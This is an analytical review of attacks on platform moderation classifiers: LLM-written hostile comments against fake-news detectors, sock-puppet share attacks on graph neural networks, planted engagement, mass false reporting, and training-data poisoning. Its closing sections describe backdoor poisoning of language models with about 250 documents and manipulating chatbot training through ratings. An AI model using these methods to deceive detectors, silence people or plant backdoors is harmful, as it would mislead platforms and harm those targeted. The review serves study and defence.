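Koren and colleagues preferred genuine comments because, they say, software can identify synthetic ones with 99% accuracy. Le and colleagues achieved only 68%. The abstract doesn't describe the test behind the higher figure, but a stronger classifier could explain much of the gap, since Le and colleagues used only counts of word types. A filter's success against a generator from 2020 is little evidence that it would catch comments from current language models, and even less that it would catch copied comments, which people wrote.

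A platform that stores its comments can search for copied ones, at least until the attacker starts to paraphrase. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors* (2022), an earlier presentation of the project, proposed filtering out comments with properties that make them useful for an attack. A platform could filter by influence, which it can calculate as easily as an attacker can. But a sincere comment from someone who knows that a story is false should also have a large influence, and removing it would defeat the purpose of using comments to classify stories.

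*A New Attack Surface* (Ahmed and Spezzano, 2026), the newest work in this line, makes the attacker's search more precise by using explainable AI to guide the writing of comments. Explainable AI methods find the parts of an input that drove a model's decision. Shu and colleagues promoted dEFEND partly because it could show people the comments that best explained a "fake" label. Displaying those comments would make a platform's decisions easier to understand, but it would also show attackers what kind of comment influences the classifier.

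### Comments written by language models

A current language model can write a relevant comment without special training. Tong and colleagues had three models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen-32B, read a news item, choose a misleading direction and write three kinds of comments. The news item in their example is an accurate notice from a health bureau, which reported no new cases of respiratory illness and advised people to keep wearing masks in crowds.

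- **Fact distortion** invents evidence. The comment claimed that the hospital had reported dozens of new cases.
- **Logical confusion** draws a false conclusion. The comment asked why people should still wear masks if nobody was ill, and suggested that the data might be fake.
- **Emotional manipulation** uses fear. The comment cited a friend in the hospital who said that officials were hiding deaths.

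Two graduate students checked 540 of the comments and judged 90.6% of them relevant, natural and true to their type. Unlike MALCOM's remark about a conservative, these comments would also mislead human readers. The attacker could therefore damage an article's reputation even if the comments did not affect the detector's output.

Tong and colleagues tested the comments on two collections of Chinese posts, Weibo16 and Weibo20, and one of English posts, RumourEval-19. They measured F1 separately for real and fake items and averaged the two. These are some of the results for Weibo16:

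| Detector | Original comments | Hostile comments | Hostile comments, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, a language model | 0.831 | 0.282 | 0.716 |
| dEFEND | 0.902 | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| Dual-CAN | 0.895 | 0.366 | 0.578 |
| GenFEND | 0.915 | 0.578 | 0.867 |
| CogniDir, the researchers' own | 0.955 | 0.792 | 0.945 |

Under attack, Qwen2.5-32B scored below the 0.38 that a detector would get by labeling every item in the test set (112 real and 70 fake) as real. The comments must have misled the model, which seems to have given them more weight than the article.

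That collapse depended on a technical setting. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness. When Tong and colleagues turned this off, the model's score fell from 0.805 to 0.495, a serious but much smaller drop. The recovery after retraining was also smaller, with the score rising only to 0.529. It is unclear what retraining means for this model, since the paper describes the language models as working without task-specific training.

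Hostile comments could make GenFEND label real news as fake and fake news as real. On Weibo16, they changed 36.4% of its correct "real" labels and 47.9% of its correct "fake" labels. On Weibo20, "real" labels were easier to change than "fake" ones, at 39.0% against 31.6%. A platform that guards only against hoaxes getting through would miss attacks that get real news labelled as fake.

The test sets were small. Weibo16 had 182 test items, Weibo20 had 296 and RumourEval-19 had only 55, of which 16 were fake. One item in RumourEval-19 accounts for almost two percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between detectors on that set mean little.

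The figures for different numbers of comments are harder to interpret. The average attack success rate rose from 14.5% with no hostile comments to 28.7% with three. The paper defines a successful attack as one where a correct decision becomes wrong after someone adds comments, so the rate without added comments should be zero. Tong and colleagues don't explain the 14.5%. If it represents ordinary errors or some other change to the inputs, three hostile comments added about 14 percentage points, not 29.

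### Training a detector on hostile comments

CogniDir's defence is to include hostile comments in the training data, with the correct label for each article. The idea is that the detector learns to reach the right verdict despite them. What is new is the way the system chooses the mix. After each round of training, it tests the detector against each kind of comment and calculates a vulnerability score:

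s = −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q)

Here, a is the detector's accuracy against that kind of comment, and q is its typical confidence in the correct label. The system then adds 1 to each of the three scores and divides the next round's comments in proportion to the results.

Accuracy improved most against emotional manipulation, from 0.59 in the first round to 0.82 by the end. It rose from 0.69 to 0.83 against logical confusion and from 0.82 to 0.90 against fact distortion.

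It is unclear whether the adaptive mix is responsible for the results. If the detector's confidence matched its accuracy in the first round, the three vulnerability scores would be 0.47, 0.62 and 0.68, which gives shares of 31%, 34% and 35%. The system distributes only six comments per article, so after rounding, each kind gets two, the same as in an even split. Yet when Tong and colleagues replaced the scores with random ones, F1 fell by about 16 points on average, a surprisingly large drop for a step that often seems to change so little.

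Tong and colleagues report that retraining reduced the average attack success rate by 45%, to 11.6%. Before retraining, their averages were 20.6% for fact distortion, 24.1% for logical confusion and 28.3% for emotional manipulation. The mean of these is 24.3%, so if these are the right figures to compare, the reduction is about 52% and they understate it. But 11.6% is lower than the 14.5% measured without hostile comments, so retraining must have done more than make the detector resist such comments.

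On RumourEval-19, a detector called L-Defense scored 0.610 with the original comments, 0.343 with hostile ones, and 0.709 with hostile ones after retraining. Sabotage should not make articles easier to classify, so the detectors may have learned a shortcut. Each hostile comment in the experiment supports the wrong label, so a detector that learns to recognise such comments can predict the opposite.

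When a single language model wrote the comments for both training and testing, CogniDir scored 0.924 under attack on RumourEval-19, compared with 0.822 without an attack. Tong and colleagues suspected that it had learned to recognise that model's style, so they mixed comments from three models. The score under attack then fell to 0.812. But the same three models still wrote both the training and the test comments, and the researchers did not thoroughly test the defence against unfamiliar models or prompts.

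If a detector on a real platform used such a shortcut, an attacker could exploit it. Whoever runs the Page behind the false death notice could use sock puppets to post crude, obviously manipulative doubts about it. A detector that had learned to treat such doubts as evidence for a post might then label the notice true. Nobody has shown that CogniDir fails this way, but a test would be simple, since it only requires hostile comments that argue for the correct label.

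### YouTube's advertising decisions in 2019

All of these experiments used research models. The clearest public example of comments affecting a platform's decision concerns advertising. In February 2019, YouTuber Matt Watson posted a video showing that apparent paedophiles were using comments to exploit videos of children. Gizmodo reported that they shared contact information and timestamped particular scenes. Several large companies, including Nestlé and Disney, withdrew their advertising.

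Jessica Ballinger, who published videos about her family to 1.2 million subscribers, complained that several recent ones had lost their advertising. According to Tubefilter (2019), YouTube acknowledged that the videos themselves were suitable for advertisers. The company's support account explained that "inappropriate comments could result in your video receiving limited or no ads" (TheWrap, 2019). Ballinger objected that this punished creators for what other people wrote.

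Engadget's *YouTube is proactively blocking ads on videos prone to predatory comments* (2019) described a fear among creators that hostile groups would fill comment sections with offensive material to cost them ad revenue. A stranger could do this without altering the video. The article presented this as a risk, not as something that had already happened.

YouTube told Engadget that it was limiting advertising on specific videos it considered at risk of predatory comments. Some videos lost advertising before any bad comments appeared. This suggests that YouTube predicted the risk at least partly from the video itself. If so, sabotage through comments would matter less, but creators would have no bad comments to remove. YouTube's statements don't show whether it also used existing comments.

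Within days, YouTube went further and turned off comments on most videos featuring minors, as YouTube (2019) confirmed in a letter to creators that April. Fortune (2019) reported that some channels could keep their comments if they moderated them actively and showed a low risk of predatory behaviour. YouTube also introduced a new comment classifier, which it said was twice as effective at removing comments that broke its rules. Removing a comment penalises the commenter, so a saboteur gains nothing from posting it. These statements all date from 2019 and are not evidence of how YouTube decides on advertising today.

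Requiring creators to moderate comments helps honest ones defend against demotion attacks. On a system that uses comments to detect hoaxes, the same power would help a dishonest author carry out a promotion attack. Suppose the text of the false death notice scores −1 in the averaging example, with four neutral comments and two disbelieving ones that score +2 each. The total is 0.33, so the detector labels the post fake. If the Page deletes one of the disbelieving comments, the total drops to −0.2 and the post passes. An outsider can't delete comments and would have to add two neutral ones to get the same result.

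A platform could prevent this by counting comments even after the author deletes them. But then an honest newspaper could no longer protect its article by deleting comments that call it a hoax, and would have to rely on the platform to recognise those comments as an attack.

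## Attacks through shares, account histories and planted engagement

Some fake-news detectors look at who shared a post and what else those accounts have shared, because an account that has spread several hoaxes is probably more likely than most to spread another. An attacker who controls suitable accounts can therefore influence the detector's decision by sharing the post, without editing it or commenting on it. If the shares add no text, a filter that looks for suspicious wording has nothing in them to check.

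### How a graph-based detector classifies a post

These detectors treat sharing records as a graph, a set of points connected by lines. In a common design, every account and every post is a point, and a line connects each account to each post it shared. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies each point using that point's features and those of its neighbours, the points directly connected to it.

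Each point starts as a list of numbers. For a post, the numbers represent its text. For an account, they represent what it has posted in the past. The GNN then updates the lists in rounds. For a post v, each round calculates

h′(v) = σ(h(v) ⊕ AGG(h(u) for every account u that shared v))

Here h(v) is the post's current list, and AGG combines the lists of the accounts that shared it, for instance by averaging them. The symbol ⊕ adds or joins the two results, and σ is a simple mathematical function. Accounts get new lists in the same way from the posts they shared, so after two rounds the list for the false death notice also reflects the other posts its sharers passed on. A final step turns this list into a probability that the notice is fake.

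A simplified version replaces each list with a single score from 0 (real) to 1 (fake), and labels a post fake if its final score is above 0.5. An account's score is the average text score of the posts it shared. A post's final score is the average of its own text score and the mean score of the accounts that shared it. Suppose the text of the death notice scores 0.5, because the wording could be true or false. Three accounts shared it, and each also shared an obvious hoax that scores 0.9.

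| Situation | Sharers' mean score | Notice's final score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.60 | Fake |
| Direct attack: two accounts with good records also share the notice | 0.48 | 0.49 | Real |
| Indirect attack: the three original accounts each share two trusted posts | 0.40 | 0.45 | Real |

In a direct attack, accounts with good records share the target. The two accounts in the example had each shared nine trusted posts that score 0.1, so they score only 0.14 even after sharing the notice. In an indirect attack, accounts that have already shared the target then share trusted posts. This adds no new activity to the notice, so a moderator who watches only the notice would miss the attack.

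The original author or a stranger can run either attack with sock puppets. The method also works in reverse, when accounts with a record of sharing hoaxes share an accurate report to make it look fake. Detectors that don't use a graph can have the same weakness. For example, a Page with a record of false news could presumably raise an accurate report's score on Facebook's 2018 classifier by sharing it.

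### Bots, cyborgs and paid workers

In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023), Haoran Wang and colleagues presented what they describe as the first attack on GNN-based fake news detectors. They used Twitter data on stories that PolitiFact and GossipCop had checked. The PolitiFact graph contained 276,277 accounts, 581 posts and about 1.07 million shares.

The researchers gave the attacker three kinds of accounts. They picked accounts from the data to play these roles instead of using known bots or paid workers.

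| Role | Accounts picked | Number, PolitiFact | Number, GossipCop | New shares per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots, which software runs | Those with one share | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cyborgs, which people register and software partly runs | Those with more than 10 shares | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Paid workers | Those with more than 20 shares, all of real news | 20 | 100 | 5 |

The limits reflect the assumption that bots are cheap but have little influence, while accounts with rich histories cost more and have more influence. If every account used its full allowance, the attacker would add 350 shares to the PolitiFact graph.

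The attack is grey-box, so the attacker trains a surrogate of the same type as the detector. The attacker can see the whole graph, including post labels, and can add shares but not delete them. A separate program controls each kind of account and learns by trial and error, receiving a reward of 1 when the target's label flips and −1 when it doesn't.

The researchers tested three types of GNN. A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages a point's neighbours with fixed weights. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GraphSAGE processes a post's own features separately from those of its neighbours. The table shows the attack success rate, followed in brackets by the rate for the better of two attacks that chose their shares at random.

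| Targets | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake items, PolitiFact | 92% (48%) | 33% (14%) | 28% (14%) |
| Real items, PolitiFact | 31% (38%) | 22% (13%) | 19% (15%) |
| Fake items, GossipCop | 64% (32%) | 21% (12%) | 36% (25%) |
| Real items, GossipCop | 89% (23%) | 18% (12%) | 28% (16%) |

GCN was by far the easiest detector to fool. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Haoran Wang attributed this to its use of a weighted mean, which a few unusual neighbours can shift. But on real news from PolitiFact, both random methods beat the trained attack against GCN, with success rates of 33% and 38% compared with 31%. Training would therefore not have helped an attacker discredit accurate news on that detector.

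Using all three kinds of accounts helped most against GAT. On fake PolitiFact items, no single kind achieved more than 17%, while the combination reached 33%. Against GCN, cyborgs alone reached 91%, and the other accounts added almost nothing. The combination may also have done better because it had more accounts.

### Doubts about the 92%

The researchers count every target that the detector gets wrong after the attack as a success, and don't report how many it already got wrong before. The PolitiFact test had only 62 targets, so each one accounts for at least 1.6 percentage points. Items near the detector's threshold were easier to change. Against GAT, success on fake PolitiFact items rose from 18% to 33% when the researchers chose items that the detector had rated 50% to 70% likely to be fake. The figure in the main results is also 33%, so those results may describe only borderline items.

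It is also unclear which attack the main results measure. The paper calls it indirect, which by its definition requires accounts that have already shared the target. But its paid workers had shared only real news, so they can't have shared a fake target beforehand. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as changing only the links between the attacker's accounts and the target, which would make it direct.

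The effect of an account's record is also unclear. Paid workers acting alone made GCN label 85% of real GossipCop items fake, slightly more than bots did (80%). If the detector had treated a clean record as a sign of honesty, the workers should have had little success. They did have little success on PolitiFact, where the figure was 13%, but the GossipCop detector must have reacted to something other than their good records, perhaps just the change in who was sharing what.

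Two later teams ran the 2023 attack themselves. Zhu and colleagues gave it as many new shares as the target already had sharers. Zeng, Peng and Li (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, used the original numbers of bots, cyborgs and workers. These are the success rates of all three teams against GCN on fake PolitiFact items:

| Test | Random shares | The 2023 attack |
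|---|---|---|
| Haoran Wang and colleagues | 45% to 48% | 92% |
| Zhu and colleagues, with a different budget | 16% | 97% |
| Zeng and colleagues, with the original account numbers | 9% | 21% |

With the same numbers of accounts, the success rate fell from 92% to 21%. Neither paper explains the difference, but the results for random shares suggest a possible reason. Almost any new sharing could sway the detector in the original study, but it barely affected the one that Zeng and colleagues trained. Detectors of the same type, trained on data from the same source, can evidently differ greatly in how easily shares sway them, so a platform would learn little about its own detector from these figures.

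### Attacking without knowing the graph

A platform can build several kinds of graph from the same sharing records. It can link accounts to posts, link articles shared by many of the same accounts, or trace how an item passed from one account to the next. Because an outsider doesn't know which kind the platform uses, Zhu and colleagues developed a black-box attack that adds fake sharing records, which affect the graph whatever its kind.

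The attack first uses surrogate models to estimate which accounts would influence the decision most. It then chooses which post each account shares, either the original item or someone else's repost of it. Finally, it fills each new post with text copied from an existing one. The table gives some PolitiFact results, as the proportion of items the detector got wrong before and after the attack.

| Detector | What its graph represents | Fake items, before | Fake items, after | Real items, before | Real items, after |
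|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Accounts and the items they shared | 20% | 100% | 4% | 95% |
| GAT | Accounts and the items they shared | 21% | 70% | 10% | 55% |
| DECOR-GCN | Items with sharers in common | 18% | 92% | 10% | 37% |
| UPFD-GAT | The chain of accounts that passed an item on | 27% | 48% | 14% | 52% |
| BiGCN | The chain of posts, read in both directions | 21% | 91% | 10% | 92% |

These numbers include errors from before the attack, but here those errors can be subtracted. On fake items, the attack itself added 80 percentage points for GCN and only 21 for UPFD-GAT.

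The test conditions favored the attacker. The attacker could double an item's number of shares, which is easy for an item with five sharers but hard for one with 5,000. The surrogates and the detectors were also trained on the same data, as in the MALCOM tests.

The copied text matters a lot for detectors that read it. In a separate test on PolitiFact, BiGCN got 12% of items wrong before the attack and 14% after the attacker added empty posts. Posts with randomly chosen text raised the error rate to 20%, and posts with text selected by the attack raised it to 91%. Attackers can use shares to feed text to this kind of detector, much as Koren and colleagues used copied comments. A platform that ignores comments but reads the text of reposts still lets strangers write part of the input.

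*A Survey of Datasets for Information Diffusion Tasks* (2024) lists another paper on attacking detectors that rely on user engagement, *Bots Shield Fake News* by Lanjun Wang and colleagues.

### Why widely shared posts are harder to attack

In the simplified detector, each well-regarded account offsets only a limited number of sharers with bad records. If n accounts with a score of 0.7 have shared the notice, m accounts with a score of 0.14 change its label when

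(0.7n + 0.14m) / (n + m) < 0.5

This means that m must be greater than about 0.56n. Two accounts are enough against three sharers, but 300 sharers would require 167.

The experiments show the same pattern, with attacks succeeding less often on items that had more shares. When Haoran Wang and colleagues used 10 paid workers against fake PolitiFact items, the success rate on GCN was 30% for items with fewer than 10 shares, 15% for those with 10 to 99, and 6% for those with 100 or more. Between the first two groups, the rate fell from 21% to 11% on GraphSAGE but only from 16% to 14% on GAT. Zhu and colleagues also found that success fell as the number of sharers rose, although this number had less effect on detectors that trace an item's path.

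Popularity protects a post less when the attacker can also share other posts in its community. Zeng and colleagues divide the graph into communities of accounts and posts that frequently interact. Their attack can then share the target, real items from the same community, or other fake items there. Against GraphSAGE, it succeeded on 44% of fake PolitiFact items with fewer than 10 shares and 35% of those with 100 or more. The success rate of their version of the 2023 attack fell from 38% to 24% between the same two groups.

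As with comments, an attacker thus does best to act soon after publication. This suits original authors, who know when they will post and can have their accounts ready, while a stranger has to notice the post first. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the tests leave out how real users behave during an attack. If a story spreads quickly, honest sharers may outnumber the attacker's accounts before the detector next scores it.

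### Retraining and other defences

Zeng and colleagues retrained five detectors on graphs that included their attack's fake shares. The retrained detectors gave fake GossipCop items an average probability of being fake of 84% to 93% without an attack, and 54% to 62% under the researchers' own attack. They report that retraining reduced the damage by 42% on average, but the scores under attack are still close to the 50% at which a detector would normally switch to "real". Even with an average of 54%, many individual items could have scored below 50%.

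Haoran Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms watch accounts that look good as closely as they watch bots. They also recommend watching what else a post's sharers do, because an indirect attack leaves no new activity on the post. A platform could also judge each sharer by its record at the time of the share, ignoring anything it shared later. That would block the indirect attack in the simplified example, but the platform would lose information about accounts that turn out to be hoaxers. It would not stop accounts that built up a good record in advance, or someone who takes over an honest user's account.

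Fake-account detectors have a similar problem when they judge an account by its connections. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, describes a black-box attack that adds one carefully designed fake account next to an existing one so that both escape detection. It also describes an attack that alters an account's attributes instead of its connections. The attack's developers retrained the detector on the examples that had evaded it, which made it more resistant without reducing its accuracy.

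### Planted engagement

All the attacks so far try to make a classifier misjudge an item or account, but planted engagement can work even when the classifier correctly recognises the fake activity. A rival creates or buys obviously fake engagement for the victim, and the platform punishes the victim for cheating.

Suppose a competitor buys 50 clumsy five-star reviews for a shop, and they arrive overnight from new accounts. A fraud classifier correctly identifies them as fake. The platform assumes that the shop bought them, because the shop seems to benefit, and suspends it. The same could happen to a musician whose songs receive plays from bots, or to a website that suddenly gains thousands of spam links. The victim usually can't prevent this, because people don't need permission to review a product, play a song or link to a page.

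Someone promoting a hoax wants accounts with convincing histories, which cost more, while someone planting engagement to get a victim punished wants accounts that the platform will recognise as fake, so the cheapest ones may work best. Better detection of fake accounts therefore makes promotion harder but can make planted engagement more reliable. False reports can also get an innocent person punished, but a platform knows that reports may be malicious, whereas planted engagement looks like help for the victim.

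The platform's response determines who gains.

| Platform's response to fake engagement | Owner who bought it | Rival who planted it |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as genuine | Gains reach or sales | Helps the victim |
| Remove or ignore it | Wastes the money | Wastes the money |
| Penalise the item or its owner | Risks the penalty | Harms the victim |

Ignoring the engagement is the only response in the table that rewards neither owners who buy it nor rivals who plant it. But an owner who fails loses only the purchase price and can try again. A penalty deters cheating owners better, but it gives rivals a way to harm innocent ones. If a platform suspends 1,000 shops over fake reviews and rivals planted the reviews in 2% of the cases, it suspends 20 innocent shops. That share could rise once sellers learn that the penalty is automatic, because buying reviews for their own shops becomes riskier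 and planting them on a competitor's becomes more useful.

A platform that wants to penalise owners therefore needs evidence of who arranged the engagement, such as payments or devices that connect the owner to the fake accounts. An early complaint from the owner is some evidence of innocence but not proof, since a dishonest owner could report a few purchased reviews as cover. Google took a different approach to links in 2012, introducing a tool that let website owners ask it to ignore particular links to their sites. The tool gives honest owners a remedy if they notice the links, but it also lets dishonest owners disavow purchased links after getting caught.

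The graph experiments suggest that demotion through engagement can work at least as well as promotion, though they concern "fake news" labels, not fraud penalties. Zeng and colleagues' attacks on GAT changed the labels of 69% of real items and 41% of fake ones on PolitiFact. A detector that counts sharers' records against a post is also open to planted engagement. If known hoax accounts share a newspaper's accurate report, the newspaper may lose readers as a result.

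## False reports as triggers for removal and as training labels

Hostile accounts can also attack a post or its author by filing false reports. Meta uses the term "mass reporting" for coordinated efforts to abuse its reporting systems and get accounts or content wrongly taken down. How much harm a campaign can do depends on what the platform does with each report.

### What a report can set in motion

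| Use of the report | What a false report achieves | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| It puts the post in a queue for review | A reviewer spends time on a harmless post | The reviewer's decision |
| It raises the classifier's score | The post moves closer to a threshold | Other inputs that lower the score |
| It helps hide the post automatically | The post loses its audience at once | A later review or the author's appeal |
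| It becomes a training label | The next classifier is more likely to penalise similar posts | Checks on the training data and the new classifier |

One report can have several of these effects. False reports, like hostile comments, do more damage if the platform hides a post before anyone reviews it.

Shim and Jhaver (2024) note in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* that people who misuse reports sometimes coordinate to get a post taken down. They surveyed 2,936 Americans about the reporting process, and some respondents asked for protection against false reports.

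False reports can also help an original author by keeping reviewers busy. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 posts an hour in the order that reports arrive. If the Page behind a death hoax uses sock puppets to report 5,000 harmless posts first, the hoax gets five more hours before anyone reviews it. Meta says it orders its queue by severity and speed of spread, which makes this tactic harder.

### A threshold of ten reports

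Suppose a platform hides any post that 10 people have reported. Each post has 10,000 viewers, who decide independently whether to report it. The number of reports then approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which applies when many people each have a small chance of doing something. If the expected number of reports is λ, the probability of exactly k reports is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

| Post | Share of viewers who report it | Expected reports | Probability of at least 10 |
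|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.02% | 2 | About 5 in 100,000 |
| Harmful | 0.2% | 20 | 99.5% |

The rule seems excellent. If 10,000 of a million such posts were harmful, it would hide about 9,950 of the harmful posts and only 46 harmless ones.

But anyone with ten accounts can hide any post. Fewer are often enough, because honest viewers sometimes report harmless posts too. Five hostile accounts raise the probability that the platform hides a harmless post from 0.005% to 5%, and eight raise it to 59%. The calculation in the table assumed that each report was a separate person's judgement, but reports from ten accounts controlled by one person reflect only that person's judgement. Reports from separate people may not be independent either, for instance when someone with a large following asks their followers to report a post.

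If the platform raised the threshold to 25, the attacker would need up to 25 accounts, but the platform would hide only 16% of harmful posts. A fixed threshold is also unfair to popular posts. A harmless post with 100,000 viewers would receive 20 reports on average, so the original rule would almost certainly hide it.

The platform could instead hide posts that at least 0.1% of viewers have reported. This protects popular posts from false reports, but an attacker who arrives when a post has 1,000 viewers needs only one report. A post's author could also use fake views to lower the rate. If 20 of 10,000 real viewers report a hoax, the rate is 0.2%, but 15,000 fake views would lower it to 0.08% and keep the hoax visible.

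### How people report when nobody organises them

Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, let users report abusive posts and had human inspectors check the reports before deleting anything. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) studied 10 million reports from 2012 and 2013. Users could file as many reports as they liked and faced no penalty for false ones.

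Even so, users who filed more reports also had more of them upheld. The correlation was 0.80 for reports on questions and 0.92 for reports on answers, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Kayes and colleagues concluded that users generally didn't exploit the system.

Those correlations don't measure what share of reports the inspectors upheld. The correlation would have been 1 even if they had rejected exactly half of every user's reports. A campaign of a few hundred false reports would also have been too small to notice among 10 million. And because a person checked each report before the site deleted anything, false reports were less likely to succeed than on a platform that hides posts automatically.

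Reports were a poor guide to which users deserved suspension. Only about half of the most-reported 1% of users were suspended, and about 40% of suspended users had no reports against them. People who post more also attract more reports. When Kayes and colleagues subtracted the number of reports expected for each user's level of activity, about 64% of the new top 1% had been suspended. A platform that counts reports against an account without this adjustment penalises people for being active.

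### Proven campaigns and suspected ones

The best evidence of coordination comes from platforms, which can see who reported whom, when, and from which devices. In 2021, Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other government critics. Its members submitted hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets, according to *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021). They mostly used authentic and duplicate accounts, so a filter for fake accounts would have missed part of the network. Gleicher, then Meta's head of security policy, did not say how many targets lost their accounts.

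JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) describes networks linked to Bolivia's government and ruling party that combined fake accounts with mass reporting to suppress opposition figures. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) lists mass reporting as an established method of making political opponents less visible.

Journalists can sometimes observe attackers directly. For *The Insta-mafia*, published by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2021) monitored two groups. One consisted of a few dozen teenagers, apparently mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who used scripts to report Instagram users hundreds of times. A member said that he got Facebook to give him suspended accounts by posing as their owner, then sold them for $20 to $50. The other group, in Pakistan, distributed lists of about 400 targets in forty countries,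 including members of the Ahmadiyya religious minority, separatists, journalists, feminists and supporters of LGBTQ rights.

This shows that the groups existed and chose targets, but less about how often they succeeded. A Dutch teenager with more than 20,000 followers lost her account after her name appeared in the first group's chat, but only Facebook could confirm that false reports were the cause. A man in Belfast who was on the Pakistani list didn't know whether the group had ever reported him. Facebook declined to answer detailed questions on the record, but said it had invested in technology to detect coordinated and automated reporting.

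Claims from creators are weaker evidence, because creators see only the penalties. In March 2026, Adonay Berhane, an Ethiopian TikTok creator with 5.4 million followers, said TikTok had removed many of his videos in a wave of rule violations. *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* (Sugebo, 2026) reported that other Ethiopian creators had similar experiences and blamed mass reporting, often by rivals. Some also believed that people could pay to have an account taken down, a claim Sugebo acknowledged needed verification.

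TikTok rejected the article's account. In a response published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia* (2026), the company said it acts on violations of its rules, not on the number of reports. It also objected that the article's only evidence of mass-reporting services was a few anecdotes.

Even if TikTok's description is accurate, mass reporting could still work, because each report can prompt a review and reviews are sometimes wrong. Suppose reviews wrongly find violations in 1% of harmless videos. A creator with 500 harmless videos can expect five false violations if hostile accounts report them all, which might be enough for a suspension. Repeatedly reporting one video could also work if every report led to a new review. After 50 independent reviews, the chance of at least one mistake would be 39%. A platform can prevent this by reviewing a video once and ignoring later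 reports that raise the same complaint, unless the video has changed.

The error rate may be higher in some languages. Sugebo argues that automated moderation is less accurate in Amharic, Tigrinya and Afaan Oromo because developers have less training data for them. At an error rate of 5%, the same 500 reports would produce 25 false violations.

A platform error can also cause a wave of penalties. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. A creator who lost several posts during that period could easily have blamed a rival. To distinguish an error from a coordinated reporting campaign, an investigator would need to know whether reports prompted the reviews and whether the reporting accounts were connected.

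### Teaching a classifier the wrong lesson

False reports can also serve as a training-time attack. Bad training data can affect posts that nobody has reported, long after the campaign ends.

Spam filters faced this problem before social media classifiers did. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words indicate spam. It gives each word w a raw score of

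P(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A score near 1 suggests spam. The filter adjusts these scores for rare words, then combines the most informative ones into a score for the whole message.

Suppose the training data contains 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and an attacker adds 101 spam messages that contain both of these words:

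| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam messages with it | P(w) before | P(w) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Rare word | 20 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The common word's score barely changes, but the rare word turns from a sign of legitimate mail into a sign of spam.

Nelson and colleagues filled each attack message with tens of thousands of words. When attack messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter marked 36% of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure". The attacker's share of the text was much larger than its share of the messages. At 2% of the messages, the attack contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages together.

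A focused attack needs less text because it targets one expected message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who sends spam containing the names of rival companies so that the filter blocks the rivals' bids. In a test with 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000 messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target message changed the filter's decision for 12 of 20 targets.

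This attack required no false labels, since the messages really were spam and the filter's users labelled them as spam. On a platform, hostile accounts could similarly post obvious spam that contains an activist's name and slogans. Honest users would report it, reviewers would rightly remove it, and a classifier might learn to associate the activist with spam. A modern language model may be harder to mislead this way than a filter that counts words, because it also considers context.

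Spammers have tried to corrupt training data with false reports. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, described at least four large campaigns against Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to accept them. Bursztein did not say whether any campaign worked.

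*Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (Laufer and Grupen, 2022) uses the term "poison reports" for false reports that a platform accepts as true and that make it worse at recognising true ones. It distinguishes these from reports meant to harm a particular person and from attacks that overload the system.

Laufer and Grupen's case study mostly shows overloading. It covers 5,164 call records from 2017 for VOICE, a controversial American hotline for victims of crimes by immigrants. Many callers told stories about space aliens, stayed silent or played music. Staff could easily recognise much of this as spam, so it wasted their time without deceiving them. Laufer and Grupen expected language models to make deceptive reports more convincing.

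*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) suggests that ordinary users can also influence the training of language models. An attacker repeatedly prompts a chatbot so that it sometimes produces a desired answer, then rates that answer highly. If the developer trains the model on these ratings, the behaviour can appear in conversations with other users. A few hundred ratings had a measurable effect, even when mixed with honest ones. A platform that trains its moderation model on feedback could face a similar attack, but the experiment did not test this.

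### Whether the number or the share of bad examples matters

More honest data makes a platform safer from attacks that depend on the share of bad examples, but it offers little protection against attacks that depend on their number.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained language models of four sizes and planted a backdoor, which made the models produce gibberish only when the input contained a certain trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, although the largest model had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

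The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, which is closer to how a platform might adapt a model for moderation. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. But in another experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted early survive a developer's later safety training.

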